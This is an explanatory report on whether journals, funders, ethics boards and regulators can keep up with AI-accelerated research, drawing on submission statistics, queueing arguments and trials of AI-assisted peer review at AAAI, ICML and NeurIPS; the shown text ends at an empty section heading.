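# Peer review, funding and regulatory approval as limits on AI-accelerated research

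## What do journals, funders, ethics boards and regulators do, and when does their capacity limit research?

Journals and conferences choose which papers to publish, usually on the advice of other scientists (peer review). Preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, screen submissions. Funders choose which projects to pay for, ethics boards decide whether a study on people or animals may begin, and regulators decide whether a company may sell a drug or a medical device. The term "reviewing body" covers all of these.

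AI has made papers, grant proposals and drug candidates easier to produce, but the number of people who review them does not seem to have kept up. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, notes that major publishers report submissions growing by around 20 percent a year or more while editors struggle to recruit qualified reviewers. If AI keeps increasing research output, checking it may become the slowest stage of science. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of case studies of research done with Google's AI model, predicts that the bottleneck will move entirely from having ideas to verifying them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload" the medical regulatory system run by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency.

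The claim matters to forecasts that identify transformative AI by its ability to automate science. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to make the future qualitatively different, as the Industrial Revolution did. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Karnofsky focuses on systems that could automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He thinks such systems could cause explosive progress by removing what he sees as the constraint on innovation, the scarcity of human minds.

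Whether reviewing bodies upset that forecast depends partly on how one reads "all the human activities". Refereeing a paper is a human activity, so on a generous reading any AI that met the definition would referee papers too. Karnofsky does imagine "judge" AIs that look for originality and errors, though as a means of training other AIs. But adding more minds would not shorten a year-long drug trial or increase a funder's budget. And a regulator's consent is a legal act, so an AI system does not gain the power to give it just by being good at the analysis behind it.

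These limits will affect some fields more than others. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical disciplines may speed up first, and that other sciences will follow only as far as they can remove their validation bottlenecks. A mathematician with a computer-checked proof, for example, doesn't need an ethics board. Developing a new drug runs into nearly all of them, so it is a good example to follow from start to finish.

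### One drug finding and four reviewing bodies

Suppose a US university team working with AI finds a molecule that reduces kidney inflammation in mice. The team wants to learn how the molecule works and then try it in a few patients.

It would probably apply for money to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research. NIH receives over 80,000 applications a year. Each goes through up to two levels of review, according to NIH's *2.4 The Peer Review Process*. A panel judges the application's scientific and technical merit, and then an advisory council at one of the agency's institutes judges whether it fits the institute's mission. The institute's director makes the final choice. The whole process takes nine to ten months, according to the University of Arizona's *NIH Peer Review Process*.

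According to 27 UNIHTED's *Peer Review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH)*, more than 25,000 experts volunteer to serve on review panels each year, and the NIH pays them $200 for each day of a meeting but nothing for the dozens of hours they spend preparing. At this step, the NIH is allocating scarce money. It does not decide whether an experiment may happen, so a team backed by a rich foundation could go ahead without NIH money.

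However much money the team has, an ethics board must approve the study before anyone gives the molecule to a patient. A similar committee will already have approved the work on mice, and the FDA must also allow the first human trial of a new drug. The board asks whether the risks to participants are reasonable given what the study might teach, and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. Its members are scientists and lay people, who often serve on top of their ordinary jobs. The hospital or university that runs the board often covers its costs, while commercial boards charge a fee. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius et al., 2025) cites average approval times of between 50 and 138 days.

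A journal editor decides whether to publish a paper after hearing from a few reviewers, whom the journal generally does not pay. Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe (2021), in *A billion-dollar donation*, estimated that reviewers worldwide spent over 100 million hours on this work in 2020, and valued the American share alone at more than $1.5 billion. *Scientific sinkhole*, which surveyed reviewers directly, estimated that a first review takes about four hours and a second look two, or $179 of wages per review. The reviewer's employer pays those wages, so universities in effect subsidise journals with their staff's time.

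Publication certifies research through scrutiny that, in Achim's description, "converts a private claim into a public, certified piece of knowledge". Formally, a team can post a preprint and carry on without this certification, but other people act on it. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, recalls a 2020 paper whose data nobody could verify. Because of that paper, the World Health Organization temporarily stopped giving patients hydroxychloroquine in a large trial, and the retraction came only afterwards. Publication also affects funding, because the next grant panel will want to know what the team has published.

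Finally, a company takes on the molecule and tests it in three phases of trials: Phase 1 for safety and dose, Phase 2 for first signs of benefit, and Phase 3 for proof of benefit in larger groups. Bloomberg's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026) says that getting a drug through all the stages costs more than $1 billion on average and takes about a decade, and that about 90% of drugs never make it. The company then applies to the FDA for permission to sell the drug. The FDA's salaried staff examine the evidence, and applicants' fees pay for much of their work, with taxpayers paying for the rest. Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi, in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026), describe approval as "a public judgment of safety and efficacy".

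The harm from overload depends on which function is overloaded. Late permission holds up all the work that depends on it. Work can continue when certification is late, but other people have to decide for themselves how far to trust it. A funder that receives more applications may still decide all of them on time but reject more of them.

### Queues

A reviewing body's throughput is the number of cases it decides in a given period. Its turnaround time is the time from the submission of a case to the decision on it. A long turnaround time doesn't prove that throughput is low, though people often assume it does. A journal that takes four months over every paper can still decide a thousand papers a year, because it handles many at once.

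Peer review can take months even when the reviewing itself takes only hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks, and another in which reviewers spent only about six hours on each review. At that rate, three reviewers would spend a little over two working days in total. For most of the 17 weeks, the editor is presumably looking for reviewers or the paper is waiting for someone to act on it.

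What connects volume to delay is the load ratio: the rate at which cases arrive divided by the highest rate at which the body can decide them. The simplest formula in queueing theory gives the average time that a case spends in the system, including the time somebody spends working on it:

mean time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a body can decide 100 cases a month and 90 arrive, the mean time to a decision is 1/10 of a month, or about three days. If 99 arrive, it is a whole month. A 10% increase in arrivals has made the mean time ten times as long and raised the average number of cases on hand from 9 to 99. If 110 arrive each month, the formula no longer applies, because there is no stable average. The backlog grows by 10 cases a month, reaching 120 after a year, until the body adds capacity or fewer cases come in.

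The formula assumes that cases arrive at random around a steady average rate, and that a single server handles them one at a time, taking a randomly varying time over each. Queues form because cases bunch together, and a body with little slack takes a long time to clear them. If cases arrived at perfectly even intervals and each took the same effort, even 99 a month would cause no queue. The single server is the less realistic assumption. A journal has hundreds of reviewers working in parallel, so each paper takes weeks even when nothing is ahead of it, but the extra waiting stays small until the load ratio is closer to 1. Funders usually collect applications up to a deadline and judge them in batches. The formula therefore doesn't imply that a real journal could decide in three days. But in real bodies, too, delay grows slowly at first, then very steeply as the load ratio nears 1, and without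 limit above 1.

Counting cases can also mislead, because cases differ in size. Naito prefers to count reviewer time and states the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L is the reviewer time each requires, and C is the reviewer time available. In Naito's patent example, an application with three claims and a ten-page specification is a very different job from one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references. If AI makes submissions longer or harder to place, the load can rise even if the number of submissions does not.

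An overloaded body seldom lets its backlog grow indefinitely, and can limit it by examining each case less closely. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that if researchers produce k times as many plausible manuscripts and reviewer capacity stays fixed, the checking available for each falls to roughly 1/k of its previous level. Turnaround time can then look normal while the review gets worse. There is some evidence that this happens. Naito cites research on patent examiners who had less time per application after being promoted. They searched less and granted more applications, and the patents they granted were less valid on average.

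Hiring more reviewers helps, but perhaps only for a while. Naito proves that if load grows by a constant percentage each year while capacity grows only by a constant amount, load eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. If load grows at 30 percent a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the number of reviewers delays this by 2.6 years. The proof is sound, but the result depends on the assumption about how capacity grows, and Naito calls the underlying constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. If capacity also grew by a percentage each year, at least as fast as load, a body that began with spare capacity would never run out. AI reviewing would have to achieve something like that growth to provide more than temporary relief.

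### Reviewers, time and money

A load ratio above 1 shows that a reviewing body is overloaded, but not that it sets the pace of research. It sets the pace only if it is the binding limit, meaning that expanding it would speed up the whole process while expanding other stages would not. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) compares a binding limit to a slow toll booth fed by seven lanes of traffic, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota. In this comparison, AI has given drug developers faster cars.

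The step that limits research is easy to misidentify. For Pearlman, it is Phase 2, when a drug has to work in the human body, and more FDA staff would not speed that up. Epstein and Niazi, by contrast, describe testing and approval together as the rate-limiting steps, and Amodei's figure of seven to eight years for a drug to pass through the "regulatory pipeline" also includes both testing and the agency's deliberation. The stage that takes longest is also not always the one that delays research. In a survey by Hebenstreit and colleagues, eight senior biomedical researchers ranked publication among the most time-consuming parts of their projects and ethics approval among the least. Yet a team can start its next experiment while a journal considers the last one, but it must wait for ethics approval before enrolling patients.

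The shortage may be of reviewer time. A journal might receive 110 papers a month but have enough reviewer time for only 100. If each review took a tenth less time, with no loss of quality, the journal could handle about 111 papers a month, enough to keep up with submissions. Adding reviewers would also solve the problem.

The limit may instead be time, because some evidence takes a minimum time to collect. One of the researchers in the survey pointed to an experiment that measured an effect three months after treatment. That measurement takes three months however quickly an ethics board or regulator replies. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that the length of drug trials in general depends on operations and biology, and hardly at all on how confident the developers are in the drug. Some of that time could still be cut. Recruiting 1,000 patients at ten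 sites is slow, but Amodei expects better drugs to have larger effects, which can be detected in smaller trials. Smaller trials would shorten recruitment but not the three-month wait to measure the effect.

A minimum duration also limits turnaround time without limiting throughput. A hundred three-year trials can run side by side and all produce results in the third year, if there are enough patients and money.

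The remaining shortage is of money and places in trials, and faster reviewing does the least to relieve it. 27 UNIHTED reports that NIH awarded $37.4 billion in grants and contracts in the 2024 fiscal year. A much smaller funder that can afford 1,000 projects would fund 20 percent of 5,000 applications but only 10 percent of 10,000, however quickly its panels worked. Better reviewing might help it pick better projects from the larger pile, and faster reviewing would give applicants their decisions sooner, but neither would let it fund more projects.

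## Are journals, conferences and preprint servers receiving more papers than they can check?

Journals, conferences and preprint servers receive many more papers than they did two years ago, but it is less clear whether they can check them all. Some have recruited enough people to keep up so far, and many editors now turn away a larger share of papers without review.

### The rise in submissions

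Many journals handle manuscripts through a system called ScholarOne. Dahl, who runs it, reports that journals using it received 33 percent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Growth the year before had been 17 percent. Achim cites company reports of similar rises at two of the largest publishers. Elsevier's submissions went from 3.5 million in 2024 to over 4.2 million in 2025, and Springer Nature's grew by more than 30 percent to 3.1 million. By one estimate, the number of published papers grew by only 4 to 6 percent a year over much of the twentieth century.

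Journal submission counts overstate the number of new papers, because a paper rejected by three journals and accepted by a fourth is counted four times. If journals reject papers faster, authors resubmit them elsewhere sooner, and submissions rise even if nobody has written more papers. Preprint counts mostly avoid this problem, since an author normally posts a paper only once.

The largest preprint server, arXiv, mainly serves physics, mathematics and computer science. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Monthly submissions thus doubled in eight years, then nearly doubled again in two. Most of the second increase seems to have come in 2026, because arXiv received 284,486 submissions in 2025, or about 23,700 a month, which was only 14.3 percent more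 than in 2024. Submissions reached another record of 42,152 in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), although arXiv had just limited how many papers each author could submit.

Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv. Submissions in September 2026 produced almost 9,000 support tickets for moderators and staff, roughly one for every four or five papers. Gault (2026), a journalist at 404 Media, reported that the moderators were struggling to keep up.

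Some of the steepest rises in submissions are in AI research. AAAI, a leading AI conference, received about 13,000 submissions for its 2025 meeting and close to 29,000 for 2026. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, relays reports of growth at two other venues. ACL, a language technology conference, received over 17,000 papers in its latest submission cycle, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. The machine learning journal TMLR used to receive 500 submissions about every 60 days and now receives 500 every 19 days.

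### Reviewers and editors

Reviewers have become much harder to recruit. Achim cites data from a major submission system in which reviewers accepted 43 percent of invitations in 2018 but only 22 percent in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same period, so reviewers as a group agreed to at least as many reviews in 2024 as in 2018.

Turner (2026), a computational biologist, reports in *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* that he had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a single journal in six months while turning down more review requests than ever.

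The low rate at which reviewers accept invitations still slows editors down. An editor who needed three reviewers had to send about seven invitations in 2018 and about fourteen in 2024, and had to wait for people to refuse before asking others. AI can't have started the decline, which began long before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Achim notes that at six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 percent in 2003 to 37 percent in 2015.

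Editors have shielded reviewers from part of the increase by issuing more desk rejections, which are rejections without outside review. On ScholarOne, desk rejections grew by 72 percent between 2022 and 2025, while all decisions grew by 43 percent. Editors issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances grew by about 17 percent and that decisions other than desk rejections grew by less than 43 percent, so reviewers' load probably rose more slowly than submissions did.

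Recruitment has also helped. AAAI signed up more than 28,000 people for its 2026 programme committee, nearly three times as many as the year before, and the committee grew faster than submissions. About 23,000 papers went on to review, each needing several reviews. The organisers acknowledged that some reviewers would get papers adjacent to their core fields, so a conference can fill its committee and still be short of people who know a given paper's subject well.

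The management journal *Organization Science* also expanded, from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, according to *More Versus Better*, a study by four of the journal's editors (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). Submissions rose by 42 percent, but the average load on deputy editors and reviewers stayed level, and for senior editors it fell in some cases. Some deputy editors still had more than 250 manuscripts a year. The journal's load ratio therefore probably did not rise much, but only because many more volunteers gave their time. If submissions grew at ScholarOne's latest rate, they would double in under two and a half years, and the journal would need to double its number of editors again.

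### Waiting times

The direct test of overload is whether papers wait longer for a decision, but researchers have measured this surprisingly little. *Fighting Fire with Fire*, an article in *Management Science*, proposes using AI in reviewing and starts from the claim that AI-driven submissions have hurt turnaround time and the accuracy of decisions, among other things. Dahl counts submissions and decisions but not the days between them, and Gartenberg and colleagues report workloads rather than waiting times.

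An average turnaround time could mislead, because it can fall while reviewed papers wait longer. Suppose a journal rejects 40 percent of its papers without review after one week and takes 17 weeks to decide on the rest. Its mean turnaround time is 10.6 weeks. If submissions then surge, and the journal rejects 60 percent without review and takes 20 weeks over the rest, the mean falls to 8.6 weeks.

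Some desk rejections may result from overload. The journal named in Turner's title rejected his team's paper on software practices in bioinformatics without reviewing it. The editors explained that submissions had risen dramatically over the previous few months and that reviewing capacity had "not been able to keep pace". This would appear in the journal's statistics as a fast decision. It is only one case, but it is what one would expect from a journal that has a load ratio above 1 and does not let its backlog grow.

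### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Boboris, writing for arXiv, says that AI tools are helping to drive the increase in submissions by making parts of research faster and easier. Boboris also says that open-access repositories in general are seeing a sharp rise in the number of papers each author submits per month. This suggests that growth in the number of researchers is not the main cause, since that would be expected to add authors rather than raise each author's output.

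Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tried to measure how much more researchers produce once they start writing with AI. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted on three servers between January 2018 and June 2024. To learn what AI-written text looks like, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies with those of the originals. They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first paper with signs of AI writing, then compared adopters' output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had not adopted AI. They left out core AI subfields so that the boom in AI research would not distort the result.

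AI adoption was associated with a rise in output of 36 percent on arXiv, 53 percent on the biology server bioRxiv and 60 percent on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. The smallest gain was 24 percent, for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries who posted on arXiv. The largest was 89 percent, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions who posted on bioRxiv. This pattern fits the idea that AI saves the most effort for people who write in a second language.

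Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison can't establish that AI caused the extra papers. Researchers who take up AI may have been about to write more anyway. An author in a productive period also has more chances to post a paper that the detector flags.

Even if the whole effect is real, it is too small to explain the rise in arXiv submissions since then. Submissions grew by nearly 10 percent a year from 2016 to 2024, and at that rate they would have risen by about 20 percent between September 2024 and September 2026. If every author had also become 36 percent more productive during those two years, the total rise would have been about 64 percent, but it was 96 percent. Newer AI tools may raise output more than those of early 2024 did, as Kusumegi and colleagues expected, or something else may also be adding papers.

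One possible cause is the popularity of AI as a subject. Avasthi (2026), a critic of arXiv's limit on submissions, notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, while total submissions doubled. With so much interest in the field, AAAI, ACL and TMLR would receive many more papers even if nobody used AI to write them. The two causes are hard to separate in AI research because its researchers were also among the first to use AI writing tools.

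*Organization Science* is outside that boom, and its editors can see every submission, including unpublished ones. Gartenberg and colleagues examined all 6,957 initial submissions between January 2021 and February 2026, along with 10,389 reviews. They ran each abstract through Pangram, a program that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). Pangram classified nearly all the abstracts from before ChatGPT as human, which suggests that it produces few false positives. In a check of 230 manuscripts, those with high-scoring abstracts usually had AI writing throughout.

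The 42 percent rise is from the period January 2022 to November 2023 to the period January 2024 to November 2025. Gartenberg and colleagues describe the first period as before ChatGPT, but about half of it falls after ChatGPT's release. If AI was already increasing the number of papers in 2023, the figure understates the change. For comparison, the pandemic had brought a rise of 20 percent.

After ChatGPT's release, the number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, and papers with more of it accounted for the whole increase. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that the rise is primarily due to AI use rather than growth of the field or the journal's reputation. The timing supports this conclusion, but the counts alone don't prove it. For example, a journal that used to receive 100 papers a month, all free of AI writing, might now receive 142, of which 60 are free of it and 82 are not.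 Forty of those 82 may come from researchers who would have submitted anyway and now polish their prose with AI. The other 42 are additional papers, but they could come either from people whom AI enabled to write an extra paper or from new researchers who use AI because it has become common.

Dahl mentions the growth of research capacity around the world as one legitimate explanation for the surge in papers. A sudden increase in the number of researchers is unlikely in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, because spending on research and development there has stayed at about 2.7 percent of GDP since 2020. But China and India are not members, so this figure does not rule out rapid growth there.

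Paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers to researchers who want publications, may also contribute. They would presumably target journals with weak screening, and submissions did grow fastest at ScholarOne's smallest journals. They rose 81 percent at journals that had received fewer than 15 a quarter in 2025, against 20 percent at those that had received more than 1,500. As Dahl points out, low-effort AI papers would produce the same pattern, and so would honest researchers in expanding fields looking for accessible journals. Part of the difference may also be a statistical artefact, because journals tend to receive more submissions after a slow year. At these rates, a journal with 1,500 submissions would have gained 300 and one with 14 would have gained only 11, though 11 extra papers can be a lot for a part-time editor with little support.

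Dahl suspects that AI does more damage than paper mills because authors can use it with less guilt. A researcher who hires a mill knows they are committing fraud, but one who has AI draft a paper can feel that the ideas are still their own.

Career incentives alone can't explain the sudden jump in submissions, because universities rewarded publication counts long before 2022, but they may determine who uses AI to write more. Gartenberg and colleagues tested this with a list of 24 business journals that the University of Texas at Dallas has used to rank schools since 2005. Some schools greatly increased their output in those journals after the list appeared. The researchers matched 48 of them with 48 schools that had a similar earlier record but had responded less. After ChatGPT, the more responsive schools increased their submissions to *Organization Science* by about 0.1 papers a month more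 than the others, or a little over one extra paper per school each year. Papers with AI writing made up the entire difference. When the researchers left out schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the gap shrank to 0.067 and was only marginally significant.

### Weak papers and good ones

A large increase in weak papers slows science only if it makes good papers wait longer or get less careful attention. If editors can spot the weak ones in minutes, the increase mainly inconveniences them.

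AI may have made weak papers harder to spot. Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of preprint abstracts by sentence and word length, then checked whether each preprint later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference. Editors who used to take sophisticated prose as a rough sign of careful work now have to judge the substance instead, so each submission takes longer to check, while the number of submissions is also rising. Paper length does not seem to be adding much to that time. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025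 and found that length grew fastest during the pandemic, before ChatGPT.

At *Organization Science*, editors still seem able to tell weak papers from strong ones. These are the outcomes that Gartenberg and colleagues report for papers submitted after ChatGPT's release:

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected at the desk | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
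| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Papers with a lot of AI writing did much worse, though the editors probably did not know which ones they were. AI writing may be more common in weak papers without being what makes them weak. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the difference in decisions between those with more and less AI writing was no longer statistically significant. Either explanation has about the same implications for the editors' workload.

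Organization Science's *More Versus Better, Part III*, an essay by the same editors, argues that every weak paper that gets a review slot takes it from a paper that deserved one. The table suggests that this has been a limited problem at their own journal. Of the 2,475 papers that passed the editors' initial screening, only 144, or 6 percent, had abstracts that scored above 70 percent, and 18 percent had abstracts that scored above 30 percent. The number of slots also wasn't fixed, since the journal handled more papers without increasing the load on each reviewer. The extra work fell mostly on the editors who did the screening, and they could have spent that time on better papers or on their own research.

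Some of the additional papers are good. Papers with light AI use, scoring 15 to 30 percent, did at least as well as those with almost none. The journal invited revisions of 485 papers, and 156 of them, about a third, scored above 15 percent for AI use. Editors can't reject papers like these without review, so if AI helps people write more of them, better screening won't spare reviewers the extra work.

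If many weak papers were getting past reviewers, the scientific literature might show it. Bekkerman and colleagues looked for such changes in papers from five disciplines. Certain words became much more common after 2022, but the density of scientific terms kept rising, and most earlier trends in the structure and variety of papers continued. These measures don't show whether a paper's conclusions are correct. About half of the papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and those articles can't show how many weak papers journals rejected. The data end in 2025, before most of arXiv's recent surge.

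A more direct test would be to check whether the papers a journal accepts, and so has judged good, wait longer than they did before 2023. Even this test would miss papers like Turner's, which the journal rejected before anyone had judged it. His team had already posted it as a preprint, so the rejection delayed its certification but not other scientists' access to it.

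## Can AI do the reviewing?

AI can write a detailed review of a paper within hours, for less than a dollar. It helps a reviewing body get through more work only if it saves people more time than they spend reading and checking its reviews. In the largest trial so far, many researchers found AI reviews useful, but the organisers had not designed the trial to save anyone time.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

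For its 2026 conference, AAAI nearly tripled its programme committee and also produced an AI review of each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.

A program first converted each PDF into text, with equations and tables in a form that a language model reads more reliably. In early tests with PDFs alone, the model had misread mathematical notation. GPT-5 then examined the paper in five stages, each with its own instructions and access to the findings of earlier stages. The last column of the table comes from a separate test, described below.

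| Stage | What the model examined | Planted errors the final review caught |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Whether the paper fills a real gap and its evidence supports its main claim | 67% |
| Presentation | Clarity and organisation | 57% |
| Evaluations | Comparisons, datasets and statistics | 75% |
| Correctness | Equations, proofs, algorithms, figures and tables | 76% |
| Significance | How the work compares with published research | 45% |

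The model could run code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It combined its findings into a draft review, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported criticisms, and revised it. People inspected the output for the first 30 percent of the papers before letting the system finish the rest. A second model then flagged reviews that might reveal an author's identity or contain biased judgments, and people inspected those too.

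The run took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits. *Scientific sinkhole* estimated the wages for one human review at $179.

To test the system's accuracy, Biswas and colleagues had a model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 64 percent of them, while a single prompt asking for a review caught 43 percent. These figures don't count false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to everything would score well. A model, not a person, judged whether each review had caught the error.

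The system was weakest on significance. Its significance stage caught 53 percent of the planted significance errors, but only 45 percent made it into the final review, so the system sometimes found an important weakness and then left it out.

AAAI also invited authors and committee members to rate individual human and AI reviews, and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was 0.67 points, for identifying technical errors. Human reviews did better on the other three: respondents thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues, made more technical errors of their own and gave more unhelpful suggestions. The most common complaint in written comments was that AI reviews judged novelty and significance poorly.

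Overall, 53.9 percent of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 percent did not. Among committee members, 46.6 percent said the AI review had found problems that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4 percent said it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8 percent said it had changed their view of the paper.

The respondents chose to answer, so people with strong opinions about AI may be overrepresented. The overall comparison also mixes authors and committee members in different proportions. Authors gave 65 percent of the responses about human reviews but only 29 percent of those about AI reviews, and they may be harsher on the people who rejected their papers. When Biswas and colleagues reported the two groups separately, AI's advantages were larger among authors than among committee members.

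A more basic limit is that the AI did not replace any human reviewers. Every paper still received at least two human reviews in the first phase, and the AI gave no score or recommendation. Replacing one human review per paper, at four to six hours each, would have saved reviewers roughly 92,000 to 138,000 hours. Instead, the committee had an extra document to read for each paper, and some members complained about its length.

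The pilot therefore can't show whether a conference could manage with fewer human reviews. The 13.8 percent figure is ambiguous because the AI reviews may have seldom changed anyone's mind either because they added little or because they mostly agreed with the human reviews. If they mostly agreed, one of the human reviews might have been unnecessary. A conference could test this by replacing one human review with an AI review for a random subset of papers and comparing the decisions.

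### Trials of AI assistance

Other trials have kept human reviewers and given them AI help. In an early trial at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, an AI tool commented on reviewers' drafts. About 27 percent of the reviewers who received comments did extra work to revise their reviews, which became longer and more informative.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, which received 24,661 submissions. The conference's strict policy banned reviewers from using language models, while its permissive policy let them use a model to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Submitters of 16,877 papers accepted either policy, and the organisers moved a random tenth of these papers to the strict one.

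The policy made almost no difference to decisions. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the papers it had moved to the strict policy and 26.5 percent of the rest. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 percent longer, and area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions, rated those reviews very slightly better.

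This is good evidence about the policies but weaker evidence about AI, because many reviewers broke the rules. The organisers also assigned some willing reviewers to a policy at random, and Kim and colleagues ran a sample of their reviews through Pangram, the detector used in the *Organization Science* study. Pangram classified 48 percent of the reviews as human-written under the ban and 35 percent under the permissive policy. By that measure, AI use differed by 13 percentage points between the groups, so the difference in their scores would be about an eighth of any effect AI has on scores.

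Among the 940 papers that had a reviewer from each group, the trial could rule out an average score difference of more than about 0.07 points. If Pangram's figures are right, AI use could still shift scores by half a point. The gap in AI use between the policies was much bigger in a survey after the conference, in which 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, compared with 91.5 percent of those under the permissive policy. The survey figures include reviewers who had chosen their policy. If they are closer to the truth than Pangram's, the effect of AI on scores must be small.

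In the same survey, 76.3 percent of the reviewers who had used AI said it saved them time, and 12.5 percent said it made reviewing take longer. Nobody timed the reviewers, so the trial does not show how many more papers they could have handled.

NeurIPS, a third machine learning conference, designed an experiment for 2026 that should better isolate the effect of AI. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without AI, to use a built-in AI tool freely, or to use the tool with structured guidance. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group each came from. NeurIPS plans to collect those assessments, logs of the conversations with the AI, and a survey, so the experiment may still not show how many hours the tool saves. Results do not seem to be out yet.

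Cheating could also blur this comparison. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with unapproved AI models, but ICML's experience suggests that some reviewers in the group without AI will do so anyway.

Some venues have relied on AI more heavily. *AiraXiv* (2026) describes a platform that returned complete AI reviews in about ten hours on average. The correlation between its AI scores and the final human decisions was 0.43. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the AI would score the accepted one higher 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. That might be good enough to decide which papers an editor should read first. If the AI made the decisions itself, it would often favor papers that humans rejected over papers they accepted.

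Researchers disagree about how much of the reviewing AI should do. In the ICML survey, 53.9 percent of respondents supported a pilot of clearly labelled AI reviews, either for all papers or for authors who opted in, and 29.9 percent opposed any use of fully automated reviews. Some of the reviewers who had avoided AI objected in principle because they thought authors were owed a fellow scientist's judgment, however capable the model.

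### When reviewers hand in AI reviews

Many reviewers already use AI without permission. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (Parra, Haiduc and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the makers of Pangram, an AI-text detector, that found over 15,000 fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026.

ICML marked its papers so that it could detect some of the reviewers who gave them to a model despite the ban. It caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and rejected 497 of their submissions. But the method flagged only about 1.5 percent of the reviews written under the ban, while 22.5 percent of reviewers admitted using AI. Some of those reviewers had only polished their own text, which the marking would not reveal. General-purpose detectors don't solve the problem, because they often mistake human reviews polished by AI for reviews written by AI.

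Reviewers who admitted inappropriate AI use often blamed their workload, so overload may produce AI reviews as well as delays. Secret AI use might even be one reason conferences have kept up with submissions. But it also means that an editor who appears to have three expert opinions may have fewer.

AI use might also change review scores. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for signs of AI writing in over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. They used one human review of each ICLR paper as a rough measure of its quality and compared the remaining reviews. When that human review gave a paper 3 or lower out of 10, AI-assisted reviews scored it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other human reviews did. The gap disappeared for good papers.

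This leniency may come from haste rather than AI, since reviewers in a hurry may both use AI more and give safer, middling scores. The ICML trial assigned its two AI policies at random and found no difference in scores, which fits that explanation. The result would also fit if the leniency came from letting AI judge the paper, because both policies banned that.

When Sharma and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write entire reviews, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality. They then gave the model the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it which to accept. It accepted 19 percent, while the human area chairs had accepted 47 percent. GPT-4o was too generous when it wrote reviews and too strict when it decided which papers to accept, so a venue would have to calibrate an AI's verdicts for each task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better.

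An AI's verdict on a paper may also have little connection to the reasons it gives. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models summarise a paper, criticise it, suggest improvements and then decide whether to accept it. The decisions did not consistently follow from the criticisms. Their main model was small, so this too may be less true of the best systems, but the finding supports AAAI's choice to have its AI list problems and leave the verdict to people.

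### Shared errors and manipulation

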